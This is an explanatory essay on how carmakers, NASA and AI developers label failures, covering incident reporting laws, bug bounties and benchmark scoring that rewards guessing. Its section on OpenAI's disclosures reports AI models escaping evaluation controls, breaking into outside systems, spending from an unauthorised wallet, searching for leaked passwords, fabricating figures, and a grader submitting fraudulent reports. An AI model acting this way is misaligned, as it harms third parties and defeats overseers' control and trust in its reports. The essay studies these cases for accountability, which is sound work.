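GM hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why it had taken so long to recall cars with a defective switch. In *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), his statement to a Senate subcommittee, he reported that a single engineer had approved the switch even though it fell far below GM's own specification. The people investigating the Chevrolet Cobalt, one of the affected cars, did not learn this until 2013.

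In 2004 and 2005 those investigators knew that the Cobalt could stall on the road, but not that turning the key also disabled the airbags. They reasoned that a driver could still steer a stalled car to the roadside, so they classified the problem as a non-safety issue. GM Authority (2014) quotes Valukas's finding that staff saw it as a matter of "customer convenience". Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect* describes a quality manager on the Cobalt programme who had a moving stall himself and still did not consider it a safety issue.

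The classification changed what GM's committees had to decide. They debated whether each possible repair was worth its cost, and Valukas attributes that focus to their failure to recognize a safety defect. One presentation in March 2005 listed two "best solutions", neither of which improved the switch. In June GM opened an investigation into the stalls and closed it five days later, planning to send dealers a bulletin about key inserts.

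The milder name also changed who heard about the problem. According to Valukas's *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014), GM sent dealers, but not customers, a notice in February 2005 that mentioned a possible "stall" and told dealers to advise customers to take unnecessary items off their key rings. Late that year, GM issued a fuller bulletin to dealers and to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety. The draft included the word "stall", but somebody removed it before GM sent the bulletin, according to CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014).

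Most importantly, the classification kept a legal deadline from applying. US law requires a manufacturer to notify NHTSA within five working days of determining that a defect is related to safety, but sets no such deadline for an inconvenience. In NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), GM admitted that it had broken the five-day rule and agreed to pay $35 million, the maximum for a related series of violations. The order also forbids GM to delay a meeting about a possible recall because it has not yet found the exact cause or a remedy. GM's duty to decide therefore doesn't depend on the progress of its investigation. NASA had no such safeguard when it let two flights go ahead before it had an explanation.

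### Was it an honest mistake?

The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, rejects Valukas's account that GM staff were confused but meant well. In May 2004, five months before the first Cobalt report in GM's chronology, a senior GM committee approved a safety recall of two other models because they could stall. NHTSA had shown GM a survey in which all 76 owners questioned called stalling a safety hazard. The group concludes that GM's engineers and managers must have known that stalling was a safety matter.

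This is strong evidence that GM as a company had the knowledge, though it doesn't prove that the engineers working on the Cobalt applied it. GM later forfeited $900 million in a deal with prosecutors, which is attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015). It admitted that it had failed to disclose a potentially lethal defect that kept airbags from deploying, and that it had misled consumers about the safety of its cars. That admission is about the airbags, so it is consistent with either account of what the engineers believed about stalls in 2004. The non-safety label had the same effect in both accounts, which differ over whether GM's staff believed it.

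The label cannot explain the whole delay. Valukas found that by 2011 GM staff knew of a pattern of airbag failures and knew the switch might be the cause, yet showed no urgency. In 2013 an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took the switches apart and showed what was wrong, and GM still took ten months to order a recall. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) mentions the "GM nod", GM's own name for agreeing to a plan in a meeting and then doing nothing, a habit that could delay action whatever the defect was called.

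### Words to avoid

Attached to the consent order are slides from a GM training session in January 2008. They include a list of "judgment words" that staff should avoid in reports and presentations. Some of these would be out of place in any engineering document, such as "Kevorkianesque" and "rolling sarcophagus". "Challenger" is on the list too. But so are "safety", "defect", "failure", "problem" and "serious". For some of the ordinary words GM offered substitutes:

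| Instead of | Write |
|---|---|
| Problem | Issue, condition, matter |
| Safety | Has potential safety implications |
| Defect | Does not perform to design |

Part of this advice is sound. The slides recommend reporting a "visible crack 25mm long" instead of saying that a part failed, and an engineer can do more with the measurement. They praise a driver who wrote that the windshield wipers ran for a few seconds and then quit for several minutes. They also tell staff to make sure someone addresses every risk they identify.

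The slides wrongly treat judgements about danger as unhelpful. They list "This is a safety and security issue" and "Dangerous... almost caused accident" among comments that "do not help identify and solve problems", but the driver who wrote the second one was reporting a near miss. GM had reviewed ten weeks of safety comments from employees who drove company cars, and counted 34 percent as containing inappropriate language. A report can be both precise and alarming, and someone deciding whether a crack matters needs the engineer's opinion of the danger as well as the crack's length.

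The trainers were clearly worried about lawsuits. The slides include newspaper headlines about recalls, a quote from a rival's internal memo that lawyers had used at a trial, and a warning that a casual phrase could "suggest you meant something much worse". But the five-day rule depends on a company deciding that a defect is related to safety, and discouraging staff from writing "defect" and "safety" makes that decision harder to reach. In the consent order, GM agreed that its future training would expressly disavow such statements.

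The slides date from 2008, so they cannot have caused the 2004 classification. They are better evidence of a habit of avoiding words that might attract the regulator's attention. CNNMoney says Valukas also found this habit, but the slides do not show how many engineers followed the advice.

### A feature that became a defect

In October 2020 Tesla sent a software update to drivers testing its "Full Self-Driving (Beta)" system. One new function, the "rolling stop", let the car pass through an intersection with stop signs on every side at up to 5.6 miles per hour without stopping. It worked only if the driver had enabled it, the car was already moving slowly, visibility was good, and the car detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. The speed limit on every road into the intersection also had to be 30 miles per hour or less.

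In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), Tesla wrote that the function "is designed to" let the car enter certain intersections without stopping, and it described the same behaviour under "description of the defect". Tesla estimated that all 53,822 cars had the defect and knew of no crashes, injuries or complaints from the field. If the test had been GM's preferred phrase, "does not perform to design", Tesla would have had nothing to report, because the cars did perform to design. They were defective by a standard independent of the design, because entering such an intersection without stopping may increase the risk of a collision.

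Tesla described the function more mildly in public than in its recall letter. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said on Twitter that "there were no safety issues", according to Insurance Journal (2022). But the company's letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, said Tesla had decided that "a defect, which relates to motor vehicle safety" existed in their cars. That statement had legal force and led Tesla to disable the function.

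The formal decision also sped up the process. The function had been in use for 15 months when Tesla met NHTSA about it on 10 and 19 January 2022. Tesla decided on a recall on 20 January and filed its report five working days later, on 27 January. Tesla says on its customer page, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*, that it acted "proactively". Nobody ordered the recall, so that may be true in the legal sense, but Tesla made the decision one day after its second meeting with the regulator.

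Tesla had an easier choice than GM because it could remove the function with a software update, without owners having to visit a garage. In a later set of slides, which the U.S. House of Representatives (2014) also published, GM had estimated that replacing its switches would cost $37.7 million, compared with $14.2 million for key inserts. A company will presumably accept the word "defect" more readily when the remedy is cheap.

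Problems with stopping remained after Tesla disabled the rolling stop. In January 2023 NHTSA asked Tesla for another recall, over how the system behaved in four road settings (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023)). Fortune (2023) reported that this recall covered 362,758 cars and that failing to come to a complete stop was again among the examples. The first recall removed one deliberate setting but did not guarantee that the system would stop whenever it should.

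### What the labels did to the counts

The labels had four practical effects in these cases.

| | Columbia's foam | GM's switch | Tesla's rolling stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | "Action", not In-Flight Anomaly | "Convenience", not safety | Safety defect, not feature |
| Duty | Find the cause, but not before flying | Weigh the cost of a repair | Disable the function |
| Deadline | After Columbia's planned return | None in law | Five working days |
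| Recipient | Tank managers, but not Columbia's launch review | Mainly dealers | Regulator and owners |
| Count | Missing from the anomaly record | Stalls not linked to airbag failures | Every car with the function |

The effect on the count is the easiest to overlook, because an undercount can look like evidence of safety. Before Columbia's last flight, the bipod ramp had lost foam at least six times, but only three of those losses were recorded as In-Flight Anomalies. Of the other three, one was the STS-112 loss, which had been labeled an "action". NASA noticed the other two only when the Board had it review its old pictures. A better label would therefore have added only one of the three missing cases to the count.

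NASA then used the incomplete record in deciding to fly. For the STS-113 review, its safety office estimated a 99 percent chance that the ramps would not lose foam on the next flight. The office left out the three recorded anomalies by using a run of 61 flights that began after them. It also gave the right-hand ramp, which had never lost any foam, the same chance of loss as the left. The office probably counted one loss in 61 flights with two ramps each, which gives a risk of a little under 1 percent. The Board, using its own count, estimated the risk at about 10 percent.

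In 2006 the GM engineer who had approved the weak switch approved a stronger one without changing the part number. Valukas reports that for years investigators could not understand why the accident record was so different before and after the 2008 model year, since on paper all the cars had the same switch. An accurate "safety" label would not have corrected the part number, but it might have led someone to take a switch apart sooner.

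Some reports reached NHTSA regardless of what GM called the fault, because carmakers must send it summaries of deaths and injuries that may involve their vehicles. According to the Center for Auto Safety, GM sent 19 summaries of deaths between 2004 and 2007 about parts that the switch was likely to affect, and NHTSA asked for the records behind 17 of them. It still did not identify the defect. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014) blames NHTSA for missing opportunities to analyse information it already had.

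When a death triggers a report regardless of what the company thinks caused it, a milder name for the defect is less likely to stop the report. But such reports come only after someone has been hurt, and they would not have caught Tesla's rolling stop, which had produced no known crashes or complaints. The regulator could find that problem only by examining what Tesla had designed the car to do.

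## Do AI companies record these failures as failures?

AI developers do record failures, but they have no reporting duty as simple as the one American carmakers have. Carmakers must send their regulator a summary of any death that may involve one of their vehicles, whatever they think caused it. In 2026 OpenAI began publishing some of its recorded failures, but most of the published cases involve agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) doing things nobody had authorised. If a company records an ordinary false answer at all, it usually keeps that record private.

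In 2023 Sundar Pichai gave the example of a parent looking up a dose of Tylenol. Suppose a chatbot gives that parent an invented dose that is twice the safe amount. Someone might record the mistake in the company's feedback system, its bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders for reporting faults), a public incident database, or a legally required report.

### What users report

The feedback system is the easiest of these to get into. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, lists "end-user feedback" as one way OpenAI may detect a safety incident, along with automated monitoring and press reports. Staff then follow an internal plan to decide whether the event "qualifies as an AI safety incident" and how severe it is, and they check whether any law requires a report. OpenAI describes the plan as broad in scope, so it may well cover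 a wrong dose. But the framework's section on incidents doesn't give the plan's definitions, so outsiders can't tell how staff would classify such an error.

The same framework lists four "systemic" risks that OpenAI assesses in its models: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Inaccuracy is not on the list, which is reasonable in a document written for laws about catastrophes. But under this framework, a wrong dose is at most an incident to classify after it happens, not a risk to assess before release.

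Feedback also depends on the parent realising that the answer was wrong. In January 2026 OpenAI described a way to find failures that users do not report. A reasoning model reads real conversations and looks for reactions suggesting that an answer did not help, "even when the users themselves are not aware that something is going wrong". This should work well when someone keeps rephrasing a question, but probably less well when a wrong answer sounds plausible, since a parent who believes the dose may thank the chatbot and leave.

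### What bug bounties pay for

OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March for problems that are not conventional security holes. Its announcement does not mention hallucination, but OpenAI will consider, case by case, flaws that "facilitate direct paths to user harm and actionable, discrete remediation steps". An invented dose that doubles a child's painkiller is a fairly direct path to harm, but discrete remediation steps are harder to find. Engineers can close a hole in a piece of code, whereas the causes of an invented dose are spread across the training data and the way the developer rewards answers. These scattered causes make hallucination both persistent and a poor fit for the bounty.

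The programme does cover prompt injection if the attacker's text can "reliably hijack" someone's agent and make it do something harmful or leak private information. The attack must work at least half the time. This threshold saves staff from investigating flukes, but it also excludes some dangerous attacks. An attack that works one time in three has about an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five tries.

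A similar reproducibility threshold would be awkward to apply to false answers, because a model can fail repeatedly without giving the same wrong answer twice. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for a birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates.

OpenAI's public bounty excludes jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its own content rules. OpenAI's example is one that makes a model use rude language. The company does pay for some jailbreaks in private programmes. Its *Bio Bug Bounty* offers up to $50,000 for a "universal" jailbreak that defeats a "predefined biosafety challenge". OpenAI will thus pay for unsafe output when it has defined the failure in advance.

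Google has been more explicit about hallucination. Its earlier bounty rules, reproduced in Dark Reading's *Establishing reward criteria for reporting bugs in AI products*, excluded "factually incorrect content in your own session" and named hallucinations as an example. Google directed people to "a dedicated reporting channel" for such content. Google (2023) also ruled out rewards for "issues that we already know about". Many bounties have this rule to avoid paying twice for the same information, but it also excludes well-known faults that nobody has fixed.

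In October 2025 Google started a separate reward programme for AI, with payments of up to $30,000. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reported that the programme still did not cover hallucinations. According to SecurityWeek, it also excluded prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, though Google encouraged researchers to report them. Google explained that a reward programme is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Since the exclusion is about content, a prompt injection that led to a security breach might still qualify.

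Google's reason is a good one for not paying for these reports. ISD found that 12 percent of chatbots' answers to its general English election prompts could mislead a voter. At that rate, anyone could collect a reward for about one question in eight, and Google would learn very little from each. Google can also refuse to pay for a report without denying the fault. It tells someone who reports an invented dose to use a different form, and doesn't call the answer intended behaviour.

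*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a way to record such faults without relying on each company's list of what it will pay for. Outside researchers would report flaws in AI systems on standard forms. Developers would run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and legally protect researchers who follow the rules. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to others whom the flaw might affect. A programme can accept reports without paying for them, so a broad scope need not make payouts unaffordable, although somebody would still have to sort the reports.

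### Public databases

A public database can record the invented dose without the company's agreement. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which runs an AI incident monitor, calls an event an "AI incident" if an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm, and an "AI hazard" if it could lead to harm. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) quotes these definitions. The invented dose is an incident if the child falls ill, and a hazard, here much the same as a near miss, if the parent checks the bottle in time.

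A developer could argue that the model had not malfunctioned, because guessing is what language models do, but the event would still be an incident under the OECD's definition because it includes the word "use". The harm can therefore be recorded without first deciding whether hallucination is a bug or a feature.

An incident database can record a failure only after someone makes it public. ChatGPT's false claim about Soundslice reached the AI Incident Database after Soundslice's founder wrote about it and the press covered it. A parent who spotted a wrong dose in a model's answer would probably tell nobody outside the family.

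### What the law requires

California's *SB 53* (2025) requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this results in death or injury.
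- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

An invented dose fits none of these, even if it kills the child. It would not fit even if the same answer killed 60 children, because the law's definition of a "catastrophic" risk does not cover bad medical advice. Under that definition, a single incident must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, and the model must do one of three things: give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

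Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. The office must review developers' reports but is not required to review those from the public. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office will publish anonymised, aggregated information once a year from 2027.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same four-part definition, so it also leaves out the invented dose. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they determine that one has happened or learn enough to support "a reasonable belief" that it has. The second trigger makes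 it harder to postpone the deadline by not reaching a decision, which was possible under the rule that General Motors broke.

The European Union's AI Act differs because it defines a serious incident mainly by the harm. The definition covers an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to even one person's death or serious harm to their health. It also covers certain other harms, such as serious damage to property.

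Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies this definition to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that covers particular uses, such as recruitment. A general chatbot would not normally be in this category. Providers of high-risk systems have 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone has died, and 2 if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. The EU has postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

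Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, including those behind the leading chatbots, have a separate duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for these reports. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) gives them as 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), from the Dutch AI policy organisation ALLAI, says that serious harm to one person's health is reportable under the code.

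| | California | New York | EU (most powerful general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Four kinds of critical incident | The same four kinds | Serious harm, including to one person |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Invented dose, nobody hurt | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| Invented dose, child in hospital | Not reportable | Not reportable | Probably reportable |

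"Probably" is needed because the developer could dispute that the answer caused the harm. In an example from the European Commission's draft guidance, an AI system misreads a medical image, a doctor relies on the result, and the patient suffers. The Commission counts that as indirect causation, but it would exclude harm due to "unexpected errors by the system-users". A company that tells users to check every answer could argue that the parent's failure to check was such an error. The guidance covers only high-risk systems, but a chatbot developer could make the same argument.

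The draft's definition of a malfunction could also reward a company for promising less, because it includes a failure to "uphold the performance stated by the provider" in its technical documents. If a provider states that its system gets one answer in ten wrong, that error rate does not breach the stated performance. The Commission limits this problem by also counting any function "not performing as intended", and by listing misclassifications and unexpected behaviour as examples of incidents or malfunctions. Still, calling errors "expected" could change their legal status as well as their public image.

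The EU has also tried to make reporting less frightening. According to act legal, the Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. General Motors' trainers, who told staff to avoid the word "defect", were worried about that kind of admission.

So neither state's law would have much bearing on the parent's question, and the EU's would matter only after serious harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reviews nine safety-critical industries for lessons about a broader American system that would cover harms to safety and to people's rights. Such a system would be closer than these laws to the carmakers' duty to report deaths.

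### OpenAI's 19 cases

OpenAI has disclosed several failures that these laws might not have required it to report. In July 2026 it revealed that models under evaluation had escaped their intended controls and broken into some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In early September outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had written on a German wiki for software developers, which had been almost inactive for a decade. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

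The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks. It also notes that the EU code sets deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' posts is not clearly either.

On 16 September OpenAI published six more cases and a procedure for future ones. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the procedure. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI will publish the case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, within twelve if it needs a minor investigation, and later if it needs a larger one. If colleagues overrule an employee who thinks OpenAI should disclose a case, the employee can take it to senior leadership.

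A month later the total had reached 19, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most dated from May or June. OpenAI marked two of the latest four as "critical". In one of the critical incidents, an internal model got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In a third case, a model paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet that its testers had not given it. The model's written reasoning included doubts about whether it had permission, then the conclusion that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

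One of the September cases resembles the invented dose. A model could not retrieve some earnings data it had been asked for, so it searched for leaked passwords to online services, tried to use disposable email accounts, and then made the figures up. Those figures were hallucinations in the ordinary sense, but OpenAI recorded the case as misalignment, presumably largely because of the model's other actions. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, the new procedure covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, none of which a chatbot has done when it invents a dose in reply to a parent.

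### Late discovery and late disclosure

OpenAI did not know about three of the four October cases until August or September, although all four had happened in June. The company had not given those three a milder name, because it had not noticed them. By contrast, Reuters' report suggests that OpenAI knew about the wiki and did not tell the public. Better labels could help with nondisclosure but not with unnoticed failures, which need better monitoring.

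AI developers also face a difficulty that NASA did not, because they use models to check other models. In the hospital-data case, an automated grader scoring the model's research did not consistently treat the unauthorised access as a problem, and marked some of the responses correct. During training, a grader's marks help determine what the model will do next time. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Forlini, argues that when a scoring program misses cheating, it still rewards it, which makes such cheating more likely. The grader itself can also be at fault, as on 6 October, when one of OpenAI's graders tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found in an evaluation.

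### Does disclosure answer the worry?

OpenAI published 19 failures and marked some as critical, which would be unexpected from a company quietly redefining failures as normal. Its alignment research lead, Kai Chen, told Axios that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no framework with explicit disclosure standards. That is fair, since most of the 19 cases would probably not meet California's definition of a critical safety incident, which requires actual harm or a materially greater catastrophic risk.

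The disclosures also led to repairs. OpenAI says it has blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, strengthened its security controls and grading, and extended its monitoring for misalignment to all reinforcement-learning and evaluation traffic. These measures change the system, whereas NASA responded to the foam loss before the Columbia accident by assigning a task and continuing to fly.

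The timing reflects less well on OpenAI, which announced its procedure less than two weeks after outsiders had exposed the wiki episode. The procedure also lets the company choose the track, which sets the deadline. The slowest track will generally apply to complex cases involving third parties, who may have the most urgent need to know. Publishing a weakness in somebody's website before they have fixed it could invite more attacks, which is a sound reason to delay telling the public but also a reason to tell the affected party quickly.

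Readers can also get used to disclosures. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for reporting candidly on an internal model that the company took offline until it had built new safeguards. He adds, "Not that any of the behaviors or failures here are unexpected, exactly." Vaughan described something similar at NASA, where repetition had weakened the word "catastrophe." Publishing failures doesn't prevent normalization if nobody is required to act when another one occurs.

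The disclosures show that OpenAI can record embarrassing behaviour as a failure when it has decided that the behaviour is misalignment. They are weak evidence about whether it does the same for hallucination, which is a different kind of failure. They don't include how many users reported a false medical answer last year, how many of those reports staff confirmed, or how many led to a change in the model. Even for agents, a list of 19 cases doesn't show how often they misbehave. OpenAI has widened its monitoring, so it should expect to find more cases in the coming months even if its models behave no worse. A shorter list would be reassuring only if the company were still looking as hard.

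## How does a changed definition of failure change the tests?

Safety test results can improve without any change to the system if the people in charge change what counts as a failure. This happened with the Space Shuttle's main engines, when officials stopped counting cracked turbine blades as failures. AI tests usually score a wrong answer no lower than an admission of ignorance, and companies sometimes dispute whether a failed test was really a failure.

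### Cracked blades and engines that had never failed

A turbine-driven pump fed each main engine fuel at high pressure, and inspectors found cracks in many of the turbine blades. According to Feynman, NASA seems to have begun with the practice of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aircraft. To certify an engine for a given running time, engineers had to run two sample engines for twice that time without a failure, and the FAA counted a cracked blade as a failure. A blade can keep turning for a while after it cracks, so this definition added a safety margin beyond the doubled running time.

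The earliest cracks appeared after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit for the blades. (Engineers supposed that blades took about twice as long to crack at the Shuttle's usual power level, so the limit allowed about five and a half missions of 500 seconds each.) When someone objected that the factor of two had gone, the reply was that one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks. Half of that is 1,900, so a limit of 1,375 looked cautious. Feynman answered that "we have fooled ourselves in three ways":

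1. The argument relied on one turbine, when the rule called for two. Two others that had run for at least 3,800 seconds had 17 cracked blades between them.
2. The limit equalled the time at which a crack had appeared. Feynman thought that the spirit of the rule required halving the time of the shortest-lived sample, which would have given about 690 seconds, or fewer than three missions.
3. Inspectors saw the crack at 1,375 seconds, but it could have formed earlier. Their last inspection without cracks was at 1,100 seconds, and some later experiments produced cracks by 1,150.

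Feynman adds that keeping the number high was important because one of Challenger's engines would be very close to the limit by the end of its flight.

Officials also argued that the crack times didn't matter. They abandoned the FAA's convention and counted only a completely fractured blade as a failure. "With this definition no engine has yet failed," Feynman writes. The officials reasoned that mechanics would inspect the blades and replace any that had cracked, and that a blade with no visible crack would have enough time left for a safe mission. Cracking therefore became a maintenance problem instead of a flight safety problem, much as foam strikes did later.

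Feynman concedes that this "may in fact be true." Three engines had run for a long time with a few cracked blades, and none of the blades had broken off. But three engines are weak evidence that a crack can never grow to a fracture within one mission. The FAA was considering whether to give credit for the time between crack and fracture, but only if engineers had analysed that time carefully, with known models, within a known range of experience and for thoroughly tested materials. Feynman says the Shuttle's engine met none of these conditions. NASA therefore did not know enough to adopt its new definition.

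### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

Most AI benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know." If a model assigns probability p to its answer being right, its expected score is p if it answers and zero if it abstains, so answering gives the higher expected score whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best policy under this kind of grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

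A guess at an unknown birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that guesses would gain about ten points and make about 3,640 false statements. A model that abstains would make no false statements but would rank lower, because it would gain no points.

Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten prominent benchmarks in mid-2025 and found that nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for abstaining. They took most of the ten from two popular leaderboards and added two influential tests, SWE-bench (2,294 programming problems) and Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 questions from dozens of fields). Under this grading, a faulty repair on SWE-bench receives the same score as an admission of uncertainty.

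The exception was WildBench, in which AI graders score responses to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. But its rubric gives 5 or 6 to a "fair" response with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations, and 3 or 4 to one that doesn't meaningfully help the user. A response of "I don't know" could easily score lower than one containing a hallucination.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, which measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its actual accuracy. But a model that answered every question wrongly would have no calibration error if it gave its confidence as 0 percent each time.

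The survey covers only tests that were prominent. The larger collection behind one of the leaderboards includes tests on which "I don't know" can be the right answer. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Evaluations matter because developers build their models to do well on them, which is plausible, but the survey didn't measure this. That incentive would explain why adding a few specialised hallucination tests has not solved the problem, since a developer who improved on those by making a model more cautious would lose points on nearly all the others.

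### Making a wrong answer cost something

Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scoring of the main benchmarks. Each question would come with a confidence threshold, t, and an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points.

This penalty makes honesty about uncertainty the best policy. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

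p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive when p is greater than t and negative when p is less. A model that wants the highest score should therefore answer when its confidence is above the threshold and abstain when it is below. At a threshold of 50 percent, a wrong answer costs 1 point. At 75 percent it costs 3 (the paper misprints this as 2), and at 90 percent it costs 9. A threshold of zero gives ordinary right-or-wrong grading. Several exams for people work in a similar way, including India's engineering entrance exam, the JEE, and earlier versions of the American SAT.

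OpenAI's SimpleQA results (24 right and 75 wrong per 100 questions for o4-mini, 22 and 26 for gpt-5-thinking-mini) show how much the penalty matters. The two models' scores per 100 questions would be:

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 24 | 22 |
| 50% | 1 | −51 | −4 |
| 75% | 3 | −201 | −56 |
| 90% | 9 | −651 | −212 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, o4-mini leads by two points. With a one-point penalty, it trails by 47. It gave two extra right answers but 49 extra wrong ones, so the ranking reverses once the penalty exceeds about 0.04 of a point. Only someone willing to accept about 25 extra wrong answers for each extra right one should prefer o4-mini.

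Because both models' scores are negative, a program that always replied "I don't know" would beat them at any of these penalties. Even the more cautious model was right only 46 percent of the time when it answered. But neither model was told about the penalties, and either might have abstained more often if it had been. This is why Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in the question. Without a stated threshold, developers can reasonably disagree about how cautious a model should be, and no imperfect model will be best by everyone's standard. Ideally, the penalty would match the harm a wrong answer does in use, which is far greater for a child's dose of medicine than for a quiz question. Kalai and colleagues consider that impractical for a general benchmark, and would accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds as long as the model is told what they are.

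Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, tested whether rewards of this kind change a model's behaviour. They trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable reward for "I don't know". Before training, one of them, Qwen-3-4B, got 67.5 percent right and 32.5 percent wrong. After training with a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, it got 48 percent right and 10.3 percent wrong, and abstained on 41 percent.

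The results broadly fit the theory. A reward of 0.3 for abstaining makes it worthwhile when a model is less than 65 percent sure. A reward of −0.5 makes it worthwhile only below 25 percent, which is the chance that a blind guess among four options is right. Neither model ever abstained when the reward was −0.5.

The training removed about 22 wrong answers per hundred questions, but also about 20 right ones. The score rises only from 35 to about 38 if each wrong answer loses 1 point, but from −30 to about 17 if it loses 3.

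The method was also easy to overdo. The other model, Granite-3.3-2B, abstained on every question when the reward was 0.3. On open-ended mathematics problems, it almost never said "I don't know" before training, so there were almost no abstentions to reward and it did not learn to abstain. Jha and colleagues used only about 100 test questions, so the percentages are rough, but the fall in Qwen's wrong answers is too large to be chance.

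Developers can report wrong answers separately without waiting for the benchmarks to change. OpenAI did so for SimpleQA in its system card for GPT-5, the technical report published with the model. If a developer gives the rates of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, readers can apply whatever penalty suits their use.

### What recent error rates measure

*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) reports all three rates for eleven models, from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet. The test was 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. When the models had to reason and then choose an answer, they got an average of 13.1 percent wrong. Şenol then used prompts that made each model list the facts it needed, rate its confidence in each one, and answer only if the average was at least 0.9. Wrong answers fell to 8.9 percent of all questions.

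The improvement again meant fewer right answers. The models now answered about 88 percent of the questions, and the share of all questions they got right fell from 86.9 percent to about 79 percent. They lost roughly two right answers for each wrong one they avoided. Under Kalai and colleagues' scoring, the new prompts are worth using only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about two points, equivalent to a confidence threshold of about two-thirds.

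Şenol calls the share of wrong answers the "hallucination rate", but warns that it does not capture every kind of hallucination. A model that picks a wrong option from a list has not invented anything. On SimpleQA, which offers no options, o4-mini was wrong 75 percent of the time. Comparing that figure with Şenol's as "hallucination rates" would reveal more about the tests than about the models.

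Tests of election answers in 2026 vary even more. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search with common questions about voting. In autumn 2025, 8.2 percent of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9 percent of Google's contained a verifiable factual error, but in January and February 2026 none did.

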